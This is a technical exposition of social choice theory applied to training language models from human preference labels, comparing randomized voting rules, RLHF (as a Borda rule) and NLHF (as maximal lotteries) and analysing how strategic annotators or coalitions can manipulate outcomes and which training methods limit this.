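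- Six rank a first, and each uses a different order of b, c and d below it.
- Two rank b first and a second, one with c above d and one with d above c.
- Two rank c first and a second, one with b above d and one with d above b.

Here b and c are symmetric, and a dominates d. As in the proof for eight voters, PC-efficiency requires the rule to elect a with certainty.

An eleventh voter joins with the ranking d, a, b, c. She must strictly prefer the new lottery to a, so the lottery must give d a higher probability than b and c together.

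Then a twelfth voter joins, with the ranking d, a, c, b. This makes b, c and d symmetric, so they must have equal probabilities. If these were positive, every voter would strictly PC-prefer electing a with certainty, since each either ranks a first or ranks only one of the other three above it. The rule must therefore elect a with certainty again. This makes the twelfth voter worse off than if she had not voted, because she prefers the lottery used before she joined, which was more likely to elect d than b or c.

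With three alternatives, Brandt and colleagues give a rule that avoids this problem. It differs from random dictatorship only if there is exactly one alternative that no voter ranks last. In that case, before picking a dictator at random, the rule removes whichever of the other two alternatives has fewer first places, or both if they tie. In the earlier five-voter profile where random dictatorship is PC-inefficient, a is the only alternative that no voter ranks last, and b and c have one first place each, so the rule removes both and elects a.

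### The four rules compared

The next table assumes strict rankings, at least four alternatives and enough voters for the examples above. The strategyproofness, efficiency and participation entries for random dictatorship and maximal lotteries follow Brandt and colleagues. The weak PC1-strategyproofness entry for maximal lotteries also assumes the condition on ties described earlier.

The participation entries for the other two rules have short proofs. Under the randomized Copeland rule, an additional voter can only shift each pairwise vote in her favour, though she may not change any of the results. Under the Condorcet rule, a voter can do worse by voting than by abstaining. Suppose one voter ranks x, a, b, d and another ranks d, x, a, b. Since x and d tie, there is no Condorcet winner and each alternative has probability 1/4. If a third voter joins with the ranking a, b, x, d, then x becomes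 the Condorcet winner and she gets her third choice for certain. Abstaining would have given her a lottery that was twice as likely to pick something better than x as something worse.

| Property | Random dictatorship | Condorcet rule | Randomized Copeland rule | Maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability guaranteed to a Condorcet winner | 0 | 1 | 2/m | 1 |
| Highest probability of a dominated alternative | 0 | 1/m | 2(m − 2)/(m(m − 1)) | 0 |
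| SD-strategyproof | yes | no | yes | no |
| PC-strategyproof | yes | no | yes | no |
| Weakly SD-strategyproof | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Weakly PC1-strategyproof | yes | no | yes | yes |
| SD-efficient | yes | no | no | yes |
| PC-efficient | no | no | no | yes |
| PC-participation | yes, strict | no | yes, not strict | yes, not strict |

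## When the voters are annotators and the outcome is a trained model

The same trade-offs arise when developers train a language model on people's judgements. People disagree about which answers are better, so any method that turns their judgements into a single model acts as a voting rule.

### From ballots to labels

For a single prompt, the possible answers are the alternatives, the annotators who judge them are the voters, and the trained model's probabilities of giving each answer are the lottery. Training is then a randomized voting rule. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) spell out this correspondence in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*.

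Annotators rarely submit rankings. They usually see two answers at a time and label one as better, and developers pool the labels. Let P(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b. With n annotators and no indifference, this is the majority margin on a different scale:

P(a, b) = 1/2 + (margin of a over b) / 2n.

### NLHF and maximal lotteries

The payoff in NLHF's game is P(a, b). Rescaling all payoffs and adding 1/2 to them does not change the equilibria, so this game has the same equilibria as the one that defines maximal lotteries. Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that NLHF returns a maximal lottery if training includes no penalty for moving away from the original model. Their theorem requires a finite number of answers, which they ensure by limiting answer length.

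Indifferent annotators do not bias the result if they choose at random, because their votes then split evenly between the two answers on average. If they tend to pick whichever answer comes first, the vote shares are biased, so developers need to randomize the order.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, which they asked for its favourite colour. They invented populations with fixed preferences and generated 2,048 comparisons from each. They trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with self-play preference optimization, a method related to NLHF that compares the model's own answers with each other.

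| Population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | almost always red | almost always blue |
| The same five people, but without green | almost always blue | almost always blue |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | always the same colour | each colour about 1/3 of the time |

Blue is the Condorcet winner in the first population, but the RLHF outcome is red. Removing green changes the outcome to blue, although nobody has changed their preference between red and blue. When preferences form a cycle, the outcome happened to be green, which has no better claim to winning than the other two.

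The experiment was an easy test for the self-play method, which read the true preference shares directly from the data, whereas RLHF had to fit a reward model first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also drew a tenth of each self-play batch evenly from the three colours, so that none disappeared from training. The results therefore show that training can find the equilibrium of a game with three moves. Open-ended text is much harder, because most good answers may never come up during training.

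### RLHF and Borda scores

RLHF chose red because red has the highest Borda score, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that RLHF's reward ranks answers by their Borda scores. They assume that developers draw pairs uniformly at random and collect unlimited labels, and that the reward can take any value for any answer. A model that maximises this reward therefore gives the answer with the highest Borda score.

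Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that RLHF rewards rank answers by Borda score. RLHF models the probability that people choose y over z as σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ is an increasing function. If r fits the data as well as possible, the average of this probability over randomly drawn answers z must equal the actual share of comparisons that y wins, which is y's Borda score. This average rises with r(y), so answers with higher rewards have higher Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity between the average and the share of wins back to Zermelo.

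Real training departs from these assumptions in ways that can change the voting rule. Many developers collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that RLHF then ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win. A Condorcet winner wins all of them, so this step makes RLHF Condorcet-consistent, at least under the other idealised assumptions. Restricting the reward function can also change the rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that if the reward must be linear in an answer's features, no way of fitting it can reproduce the Borda rule.

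An answer's score also depends on which answers it is compared with. In the first colour population, red beats green on every ballot, while blue beats green on only 60% of them. A calculation using Halpern and colleagues' definition of the score shows that red scores higher than blue only if more than a fifth of the answers drawn for comparison are green. Whoever supplies the answers can therefore decide the outcome without falsifying any labels.

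### Why the impossibility theorems carry over

Suppose some training method never gave an annotator a reason to mislabel. We could turn it into a voting rule by asking voters for rankings, converting each ranking into labels for all pairs of answers, training the model on those labels, and using its answer distribution as the lottery. If a voter could gain from a false ranking, an annotator could gain by submitting the corresponding false labels, which we assumed was impossible. The voting rule would therefore be strategyproof, so the impossibility theorems for voting rules also apply to training methods. With at least three answers and three annotators, no strategyproof method is certain to return the answer that beats every other by majority whenever one exists.

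If developers pool the labels, the conflict arises even without Condorcet's principle. By the random dictatorship theorem, a strategyproof method that always returns an answer everyone ranks first, whenever there is one, must be a random dictatorship. But *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can compute a random dictatorship from pooled comparisons. Suppose one annotator ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a. Every comparison is a tie, and random dictatorship returns a or c. If the rankings are b, a, c and c, a, b instead, every comparison is still a tie, but random dictatorship returns b or c. The pooled labels are the same in both cases, so no method can use them to determine which lottery to return. So with three or more answers, no method based on pooled labels is both strategyproof and certain to return a unanimous favourite. This applies to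 both RLHF and NLHF without a penalty.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) turns a training method into a voting rule in the same way to show how much strategyproofness can hurt performance. With k annotators, the model trained by any strategyproof RLHF method falls short of the best one by at least (k − 1)/k in expectation in the worst case. For methods that randomize, the proof uses Gibbard's theorem on mixtures of unilateral and duple rules.

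A reward model scores every answer rather than choosing a single winner. These scores imply a ranking, and *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves a similar theorem for rules that return rankings. If there are at least five alternatives and an even number of voters, no such rule is strategyproof if it treats all voters alike and ranks x above y whenever every voter does.

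The theorems are less restrictive when each prompt has only two possible answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose between two options in each of many queries, for people whose utilities add up across queries. A separate majority vote on each query is then strategyproof, because a false vote can only change that query's result to the option the voter likes less. Random dictatorship also becomes computable from pooled labels, since the share of people who rank an option first is the share who prefer it to the other. This setting may suit a system that decides which of two patients receives a kidney, but a chatbot can answer most prompts in a vast number of ways.

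### How labelling differs from voting

With 1,000 answers there are 499,500 possible pairs, and an annotator can lie only about the few that developers show her. This limits individuals, but it doesn't reduce a coalition's share of the labels. If developers assign pairs at random, 10% of the annotators supply about 10% of the labels on every pair. If annotators can choose their tasks, a coalition can concentrate on the prompts it cares about and supply a much larger share there. Dai and Fleisig (2024) note in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that nothing guarantees which annotators judge which answers.

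Chance also affects the result more when each pair has few labels. If 55% of annotators prefer x to y and 100 of them label the pair, x fails to win a majority of the labels about 18% of the time, even if everyone is honest. Developers may therefore find it hard to distinguish a small coalition from chance. And because a reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, a dishonest label on one answer can also change the scores of similar answers.

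Unlike rankings, labels can also be cyclic. An annotator can mark a over b, b over c and c over a, either by mistake or on purpose, which gives manipulators extra options. Suppose a voter wants y to beat x under Borda, and there are three other answers, a, b and c. If she ranks y first and x last, the other three get 3, 2 and 1 points from her in some order, and the one with 3 might win. With cyclic labels she can give each of them 2 points, so none of them gets 3. The impossibility theorems still apply, because a method that is safe against every set of labels must also be safe against those that form rankings.

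Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are very many alternatives. A large number of answers makes lies harder to plan, but it also makes a Condorcet winner less likely, as in the spatial simulations. Maximal lotteries protect against a single liar in the PC sense only when a Condorcet winner exists.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply to a related objection, that no single text will ever beat all others, by pointing to the *Smith set*, the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside it. If someone asks for a summary of the French Revolution, the Smith set might consist of several good summaries, any of which would do. But the Smith set can also be too large to be useful. Suppose that x beats every answer except one poor one, and that all the other answers beat the poor one. Then the single odd majority that prefers the poor answer to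 x is enough to put every answer in the Smith set, including the poor one.

### The penalty for changing the model

Halpern and colleagues give the result of RLHF with the usual penalty, under ideal optimisation. If the original model gives answer y with probability π₀(y), the trained model gives it with probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(λ · r(y)),

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. The trained model is therefore a compromise between the annotators' labels and the original model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues liken a model that has only learned to predict text to a random dictatorship, in which the voters are the people who wrote the text and those who wrote more have more influence. The penalty thus gives weight to a second, much larger electorate that never agreed to vote.

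The penalty makes the outcome less sensitive to narrow majorities. Kim and colleagues point out that without it, both RLHF and NLHF return one of two answers with certainty even if the annotators are almost evenly split, so a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the outcome. Suppose that 51% prefer x and 49% prefer y, and the original model gives both the same probability. With λ = 1, the trained model returns x 51% of the time. With λ = 100, it returns x 98% of the time, but only 2% of the time if the shares are reversed.

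However, the smoothing also removes some protection against false labels. Without a penalty, a coalition too small to reverse any of a Condorcet winner's majorities cannot affect the maximal lottery at all. Once the penalty makes the outcome vary smoothly with the labels, every false label changes it slightly.

### How large a coalition has to be

With thousands of annotators, one person has almost no influence unless two answers are practically tied, so the main concern is coalitions. The coalition bound for maximal lotteries also holds when margins and coalition sizes are measured as shares of all annotators. If the winning answer beats every rival by at least m, a coalition of size s can move at most 1 − m/(2s) of the probability to answers its members prefer to the winner.

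Suppose that the winning answer leads every rival by 55 to 45, so that m is 10%.

| Coalition's share of annotators | Most probability it can move to answers it prefers |
|---|---|
| 4% | none; the winner stays certain |
| 10% | 1/2 |
| 20% | 3/4 |

The bound still holds if the coalition submits cyclic labels, because it is proved separately for each comparison with the winner. But it assumes that the coalition supplies the same share of labels for every pair and that training has no penalty. A coalition with 4% of all annotators can do harm if it supplies 10% of the labels on a particular prompt.

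Coalitions also need to know roughly how the others have voted, but annotators seldom see each other's labels. Anyone can estimate a published model's lottery by querying it many times, but the lottery alone does not show which answers beat which. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists defences against coalitions whose size and information are realistically limited as an open problem.

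### One lie under both methods

An and Du also suggest that developers could make training more robust by replacing Borda-like averaging with less manipulable rules, such as Condorcet-consistent ones. The 100-voter example shows that Condorcet-consistent rules are not always less manipulable. Ten voters who rank z, x, w report z, w, x instead. This creates a cycle, and maximal lotteries then elect their favourite, z, with probability 5/11.

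Under Borda, the same lie elects w, the liars' last choice. With honest ballots, x wins with 110 points, while z has 96 and w has 94. The lie moves ten points from x to w, which leaves x with 100 and w with 104. No other lie would help them either, because their honest ballots already give z as many points as they can, and x has at least 100 points whatever they report.

In a different population, the same lie by the same ten voters can have the opposite result. Suppose 64 voters rank x > z > w, 26 rank z > w > x, and the ten rank z > x > w.

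| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Honest majorities for x | 55–45 over z, 55–45 over w | 64–36 over z, 74–26 over w |
| Borda points of x, z, w if all are honest | 110, 96, 94 | 138, 136, 26 |
| Borda points of x, z, w after the lie | 100, 96, 104 | 128, 136, 36 |
| RLHF's answer after the lie | w, the liars' last choice | z, the liars' favourite |
| NLHF's answer after the lie | z or w with probability 5/11 each, x with 1/11 | x |

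In the second population, x wins both of its majority votes by margins too large for ten voters to reverse, so NLHF's answer does not change. But x leads z by only two Borda points, so three liars are enough to make RLHF return z with certainty. The lie is also safe, because w is too far behind to win. The liars only need to know that x and z have similar scores and that w has no chance, which is much easier to find out than whether z beats w by two votes.

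Borda can also give a majority a reason to lie. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators rank blue, red, green and the other 40 rank red, green, blue, as in the first colour population. Red wins under Borda with 140 points to blue's 120. If 21 of the blue supporters instead report the ranking blue, green, red, then red's total drops to 119 and blue wins. Under maximal lotteries, blue wins when everyone is honest, and nobody has a reason to lie. The blue supporters already get their favourite, and the others can't rank blue any lower because they already put it last.

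These comparisons assume that training has no penalty. With a penalty, even the lie that backfires under Borda can benefit the liars. Suppose that, for the first population, the original model gives x, z and w equal probabilities and developers compare all three pairs equally often. With λ = 10, RLHF returns x about 79% of the time, z 12% and w 9% if everyone is honest. After the lie, it returns them about 30%, 18% and 52% of the time. If z is worth 1 to the liars and w is worth 0, they gain if x is worth less than about 0.12. With λ = 1, this threshold falls to about 0.03, but the labels have little effect on the model. Even if everyone is honest, they raise the probability of x only from 33% to 38%.

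## Training methods designed to limit misreporting

Annotators can benefit from giving false labels under both RLHF and NLHF. Some researchers have therefore looked for training methods that remove most of the incentive to lie or limit what a group can achieve by lying.

### How one annotator can mislead RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Thomas Kleine Buening and three colleagues, models k annotators who judge answers by a list of known features, such as accuracy or politeness. Each annotator has a private weight for every feature and values an answer at the weighted sum of its features. She labels n pairs of answers, and her weights determine the probability of each choice under the Bradley–Terry model. She lies by labeling the pairs as if she had different weights. She cares only about the trained model's answers, while the developers want to maximize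 the total value to all annotators.

Suppose answer a scores 1/2 on each of two features, and answer b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature and annotator 2 only about the second, each with weight 1. The total value of a is 1 and that of b is 3/4, so a method that estimates everyone's weights and maximises the sum returns a. But annotator 1 can label the pairs as if she disliked the second feature as much as she likes the first. Her reported weight of −1 on the second feature then cancels annotator 2's weight of 1, so the method returns b and annotator 1's value rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can work against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the value to the worst-off annotator.

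The lie can do far more damage when it concerns a feature that nobody cares about. The next table shows the construction applied to 11 annotators, where each annotator's weights form a vector of length at most 1.

| Feature | Who cares about it | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ten annotators, with weight 0.1 each | 0.9999 | 0 |
| 2 | one annotator, with weight 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3 | nobody | 0 | 0.99995 |

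If everyone is honest, the total is 0.9999 for a and 0.01 for b. If the eleventh annotator puts all her weight on the third feature, b's total appears to be 0.99995 and the method returns b. This lowers the true total by 99% and gains her only 0.01.

She can outweigh ten people only because their preferences are so weak. If each of them had weight 1, a's total would be almost 10 and her lie would fail. Developers could rescale everyone's weights to the same length, but annotator 1's lie in the smaller example would still work.

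### What full strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best total value, where k is the number of annotators. Random dictatorship can fall to about this level when annotators have different favourites but share a second choice. Suppose each of 100 annotators values her favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.99 and everything else at almost nothing. Random dictatorship then achieves a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would achieve 99.

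Random dictatorship never does worse than 1/k if no annotator gives any answer a negative value. Each annotator is the dictator with probability 1/k, and when she is, she gets at least as much as the best compromise would give her. No strategyproof method therefore has a better worst case, and improving on this requires extra assumptions or a weaker requirement than strategyproofness.

### Medians instead of sums

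Kleine Buening and colleagues do both. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows.

1. For each annotator, find the weights that make her labels most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. Draw a region around this estimate that very probably contains the weights she labelled by. The region shrinks as she labels more pairs.
3. Pick one set of weights from each annotator's region and take the median weight on every feature. Doing this for all possible picks gives a set of possible medians.
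4. Score each candidate model by its value under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Return the model with the highest score.

A median is harder to manipulate than a sum. Suppose the number of annotators is odd, and one of them likes a feature whose median weight is negative. Her own weight is already above the median, so exaggerating it doesn't change the median, and reporting a lower weight can only hurt her.

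This argument concerns only whether the median is positive or negative. So that only the sign matters, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average feature levels a model can produce form a *hyperrectangle*, or box, which means a model can have more or less of any feature without changing the others. The best model then has as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of each feature with a negative one. With perfect estimates and an odd number of annotators, the method is therefore a separate majority vote on each feature.

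If features trade off against each other, the size of the median matters too, and an annotator can gain by lying. The two answers from the first example, here with three annotators, show this because a model that chooses b to get more of the first feature must give up some of the second.

| | Weights on the two features | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1** | 1, 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
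| **Annotator 2** | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| **Annotator 3** | 0.5, 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| **Honest medians** | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| **Medians if annotator 1 reports 1, 0** | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.375 |

If the annotators report honestly, the method returns a, which has the higher total value. Annotator 1 prefers b, and she gets it by hiding her interest in the second feature.

The box assumption is a strong one for language models, because an answer cannot be both as short and as detailed as possible. It also excludes the cases used to prove the 1/k bound, where every answer is its own feature and a model can make one answer more likely only by making others less likely.

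Even with the box assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof. An estimation error can flip the sign of a median close to zero, which gives annotators some reason to shade their labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the gain from lying by a multiple of

κ · √(d/n),

leaving out logarithmic terms, where d is the number of features and κ measures how poorly the annotator's pairs cover the features. An annotator who labels 100 times as many pairs can therefore gain at most a tenth as much, if the coverage stays the same. She cannot manipulate κ, because it depends on the pairs she sees and not on her labels. But her pairs must cover every feature that some model could emphasise, whereas guarantees for ordinary RLHF only need data about the best model. A lie could lead to any model, so the data have to be informative about all of them.

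The multiple in the bound includes the factor 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is an upper limit on the value of any answer. This factor is about 5 for R = 1 and about 150 for R = 5, so the bound is weakest when annotators have strong preferences and choose almost without error.

The guarantee for the total value combines two errors. Using the median weight instead of the average adds an error of roughly √(d/k), which shrinks as the number of annotators, k, grows. Estimating the weights adds an error of roughly k√(d/n), which increases with k. To keep the estimation error from growing, a project with ten times as many annotators needs 100 times as many labels from each of them, or 1,000 times as many in total. The method is therefore a poor fit for a large workforce in which each person labels only a few dozen pairs.

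The √(d/k) term also is valid only if the median and average coincide in the population, because the proof treats the gap between them as sampling error that disappears in a large group. Suppose 61 of 101 annotators give a feature weight −0.1 and the other 40 give it weight 1. The median is −0.1, so the method minimises the feature, although the weights add up to +33.9. Recruiting more annotators with the same mix of opinions would not help, because the method, like majority voting, ignores how strongly the minority feels.

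### Limiting how far a group can exceed its share

Kim and colleagues try to keep the outcome close to the shares of the population that favour each answer, rather than to make honesty optimal. Let w be the share of annotators who rank a particular answer first.

- *Population-proportional alignment* requires the answer's probability to be at least αw. The number α must be positive but may depend on the profile, and α = 1 means exact proportionality.
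- *Population-bounded manipulability* requires the answer's probability to be at most γ₁w + γ₂, whatever rankings its supporters report. Here γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1, so the supporters can make their favourite certain only if they are the whole population.

Random dictatorship satisfies both properties with the best possible constants, because it gives every answer exactly its share and no group can increase its own share. But no method can compute it from pooled comparisons.

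Borda and maximal lotteries satisfy neither proportional alignment nor bounded manipulability. If 51% of annotators prefer x to y, both rules return x with certainty. This violates proportional alignment because the other 49% get nothing, and it violates bounded manipulability because the majority is over-represented. Kim and colleagues distinguish bounded manipulability, which limits over-representation, from strategyproofness. A majority vote between two answers is strategyproof but still violates bounded manipulability, even when everyone reports honestly.

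But lying can make over-representation much worse. In one of their examples, 30% of annotators rank a, b, c; 45% rank b, a, c; and 25% rank c, a, b. Borda elects a if everyone is honest, but if the 45% report b, c, a instead, b wins with certainty. Maximal lotteries also elect a if everyone is honest, but after the same lie they give b a probability of only 40%, slightly less than the 45% who rank it first.

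Another of their examples is worse for maximal lotteries. Suppose a is the favourite of 34.3% of annotators, b of 32.3% and c of 33.3%, and each group is evenly split over the other two answers. Then a is a narrow Condorcet winner. If c's supporters all report that they prefer b to a, b beats a by a wide margin, while a still narrowly beats c and c narrowly beats b. The lottery then returns c with probability 94%, although only a sixth of annotators have lied.

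### A proportional rule for pairwise data

Pooled comparisons give only an upper limit on how many people rank an answer first. Everyone who ranks x first also prefers x in each comparison, so the share of people who rank x first cannot exceed the lowest share that prefers x to any other answer. Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to this lowest share.

The next table applies the rule to the five-voter profile from earlier sections, which has a Condorcet winner. Three voters rank a, b, c; one ranks b, a, c; and one ranks c, a, b.

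| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share who rank it first** | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| **Worst pairwise result** | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| **Probability** | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| **Probability after the b, a, c voter reports b, c, a** | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The last row shows that the rule is not strategyproof. The lie makes b and c more likely and a less likely, so it raises the voter's expected utility if she values a at less than the midpoint between b and c. A group's lies work by lowering the worst results of its favourite's rivals. But no rival's result can fall below the share of voters who rank it first, because those voters keep supporting it. Kim and colleagues derive from this that a group with share w can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2. A third of the population can therefore raise it to at most 2/3.

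The proportionality guarantee depends on the number of answers, m. Only a Condorcet winner can have a worst result above 1/2, and if its worst result is u, every other answer's worst result is at most 1 − u. The worst results therefore add up to at most m/2, so every answer gets at least 2/m of its share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee a larger fraction. If half of the annotators rank an answer first and the other half rank it last, all the comparisons can end in ties. The comparisons then give no basis for treating the answers differently, so a method can only give each one probability 1/m.

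The 51% example shows that no rule can combine proportional alignment with Condorcet-consistency. Kim and colleagues therefore add a sharpness parameter that shifts probability towards the answers whose worst results are least bad. At sharpness 0, the rule is the proportional rule. As sharpness increases without limit, it approaches a rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

### How the proportional rule performed

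Kim and colleagues tested the new rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. The films chosen by RLHF beat a randomly chosen film 77.8% of the time, and those chosen by NLHF did so 77.1% of the time, but both methods gave some people's favourites no chance of being chosen. As sharpness increased, the new rule's win rate rose from 59.9% to 77.8%, while its proportionality, measured by the lowest ratio of any film's probability to its share of first places, fell from 0.49 to 0.

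When a single group misreported its preferences in simulations, the probability of its favourite rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 points under NLHF and less than 0.1 points under the new rule at sharpness 1. NLHF was much harder to manipulate than RLHF on these data, although it has no guaranteed bound on manipulability.

The language-model experiments compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on three data sets, with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common variant of RLHF that does not train a separate reward model. One data set used the colour preferences of 1,000 simulated people. The other two used ordinary instructions with labels from GPT-4.1, which simulated a population split into groups of 80% and 20% that differed in expertise or preferred style. Each table cell shows the win rate against the original model, followed by the lowest ratio of probability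 to share.

| Data | New rule, sharpness 0 | New rule, sharpness 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten colours | 61.6%; 0.088 | 84.3%; 0.0003 | 85.7%; 0.0000 |
| Expertise | 76.1%; 0.143 | 76.4%; 0.127 | 77.0%; 0.132 |
| Style | 84.0%; 0.501 | 85.3%; 0.364 | 84.8%; 0.379 |

The new rule is more proportional than DPO at sharpness 0, but for expertise the difference is tiny. The trained models also fall well short of the rule they are meant to follow. With ten colours, the exact rule guarantees a ratio of at least 0.2, more than twice what the model achieved. With two kinds of answer, it would reproduce the population shares exactly, for a ratio of 1. Kim and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to noise from using GPT-4.1 to classify the answers. They did not test whether annotators could steer these language models by lying, so the evidence that the rule resists manipulation comes only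 from the films.

### When ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof vote

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about RLHF itself. In their model, each query has two options, and people's utilities are linear in known features. Developers fit one reward to the pooled labels. The trained model then chooses between the options at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for that reward, instead of always choosing the option with the higher reward. The formula for RLHF with a penalty gives the same probabilities if λ = 1 and the original model assigns both options equal probability.

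They prove that this model gives everyone the same expected utility as a much simpler procedure, which answers each query by copying a random annotator's label. When the reward fits the labels as well as possible, the options the model chooses have the same average features as those the annotators chose. Because utilities are linear in the features, these averages determine everyone's expected utility, even if the model gets many individual queries wrong.

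If annotators always choose the option they prefer, RLHF results in an issue-by-issue vote in which each option's probability equals its share of the labels. This vote is strategyproof, as is a separate majority vote on each query. If each annotator's share of the labels is also the same on every query, RLHF is equivalent to random dictatorship.

Besides the two options and the linear utilities, this result requires that developers train on the same mix of queries that the model later faces, and that annotators choose their preferred option almost every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues bound the distance between RLHF and random dictatorship by an average of terms e^(−ηg), one for each annotator, where η measures how reliably she chooses and g is the utility gap on the query where she is closest to indifferent. If g is 0.1, the term is 0.37 for η = 10 and 0.007 for η = 50. A single query on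 which she barely has a preference can make the bound useless.

Real annotators are not fully decisive. In a data set on who should receive a donated kidney, which Wojtowicz and colleagues also use, people changed their answer 6.9% of the time when they saw the same pair of patients again.

### Why the two results on RLHF differ

When annotators are less decisive, Wojtowicz and colleagues agree with Kleine Buening and colleagues that RLHF is not strategyproof. Suppose an annotator supplies 10% of the labels on a query and values x at 1 more than y. Under the Bradley–Terry model, her honest labels favour x only 73% of the time. If she always chooses x, the trained model becomes 2.7 percentage points more likely to return x. Exaggerating this way always benefits her, and a stronger exaggeration always benefits her slightly more, so no report is optimal.

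It is debatable whether this counts as lying, because the annotator always picks the option she prefers. Kleine Buening and colleagues define a lie as labelling by false weights rather than changing individual labels, partly to distinguish manipulation from correcting one's own errors. But pretending to have stronger preferences has the same effect on the labels as making fewer errors. If everybody exaggerated as much as possible, RLHF would turn into the strategyproof vote, but the labels would no longer show how strong preferences are. The welfare guarantees that Gölz and colleagues proved for noisy comparisons depend on that information.

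The more harmful lie, about a feature that nobody cares about, has no counterpart in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model. There, false labels on pairs that differ only in the third feature would change only how much of that feature the trained model produces. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' setting, the lie works because the method also applies the false weight to the choice between a and b. Since the method maximises the reward, it then always returns b if b has the higher estimated total, however small its lead.

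The favourable result is hard to apply to chatbots because it is limited to two options and because developers rarely know in advance what users will ask.

### What the issue-by-issue vote costs

Developers who know each annotator's preferences can also implement random dictatorship directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this does not require a separate model for every annotator, because a single model that randomizes suitably can give each annotator the same expected utility as separate models would, at least to any desired accuracy.

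Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that the welfare loss can be unlimited. This is consistent with the guarantee of 1/k because they measure welfare relative to a coin toss. Suppose that 90 people value x at 1 and y at 0, while ten people value y at 10 and x at 0. The total is 90 for x and 100 for y. Random dictatorship picks x 90% of the time and achieves 91 on average, out of a possible 100. A coin toss achieves 95, so on their scale y scores +5 and random dictatorship −4.

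They find a more moderate loss on real data. Besides the kidney data, they used judgements about food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare in all four datasets, and less where majorities were larger. For the language-model answers, however, it left some annotators worse off than random choice would have, as did RLHF and the model with the highest total welfare.

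These calculations assume that the linear utilities are accurate. When Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the utilities on held-out choices, the utilities correctly predicted 87.8% of choices about kidneys and 74.5% about language-model answers, but only 60.1% in trolley problems, where guessing would achieve 50%.

### Payments and changing weights

Payment rules are another way to discourage misreporting. Sun and colleagues (2024) design such rules for training in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, as do Park and colleagues (2024) in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, such payment rules often extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a classic auction design in which each participant pays for the loss that her participation causes the others.

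In the first example of this section, VCG would remove annotator 1's incentive to lie. Without her, the method would return a, which is worth 1/2 to annotator 2. If annotator 1 lies, the method returns b, which is worth nothing to annotator 2, so annotator 1 must pay 1/2 for an answer worth 3/4 to her. This leaves her with 1/4. If she is honest, the method returns a, which is worth 1/2 to her, and she pays nothing.

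VCG assumes that annotators weigh the model's answers against money at a fixed, known rate. This assumption may be reasonable for advertisers competing for space in a model's answers, but someone with a political motive might be willing to pay, especially if a sponsor covers the payment. Developers would also have to charge people they normally pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications.

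Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward annotators with influence instead of money. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, annotators give feedback one after another, and the method combines it in a weighted average. Over time, it identifies the most accurate annotator and adjusts the weights so that honest reporting gives annotators more influence. This assumes that annotators want to influence the estimated reward, but a manipulator presumably cares about the final model's behavior. Identifying the most accurate annotator also presupposes a correct answer, so the method is easier to justify for factual questions than for disagreements about values.

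### Guarantees for NLHF

None of this section's three main papers proves that NLHF is strategyproof. Kim and colleagues show that it lacks bounded manipulability, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open whether their approach extends to Nash methods. NLHF without a penalty is Condorcet-consistent, so it cannot be strategyproof when there are three or more answers and at least three annotators.

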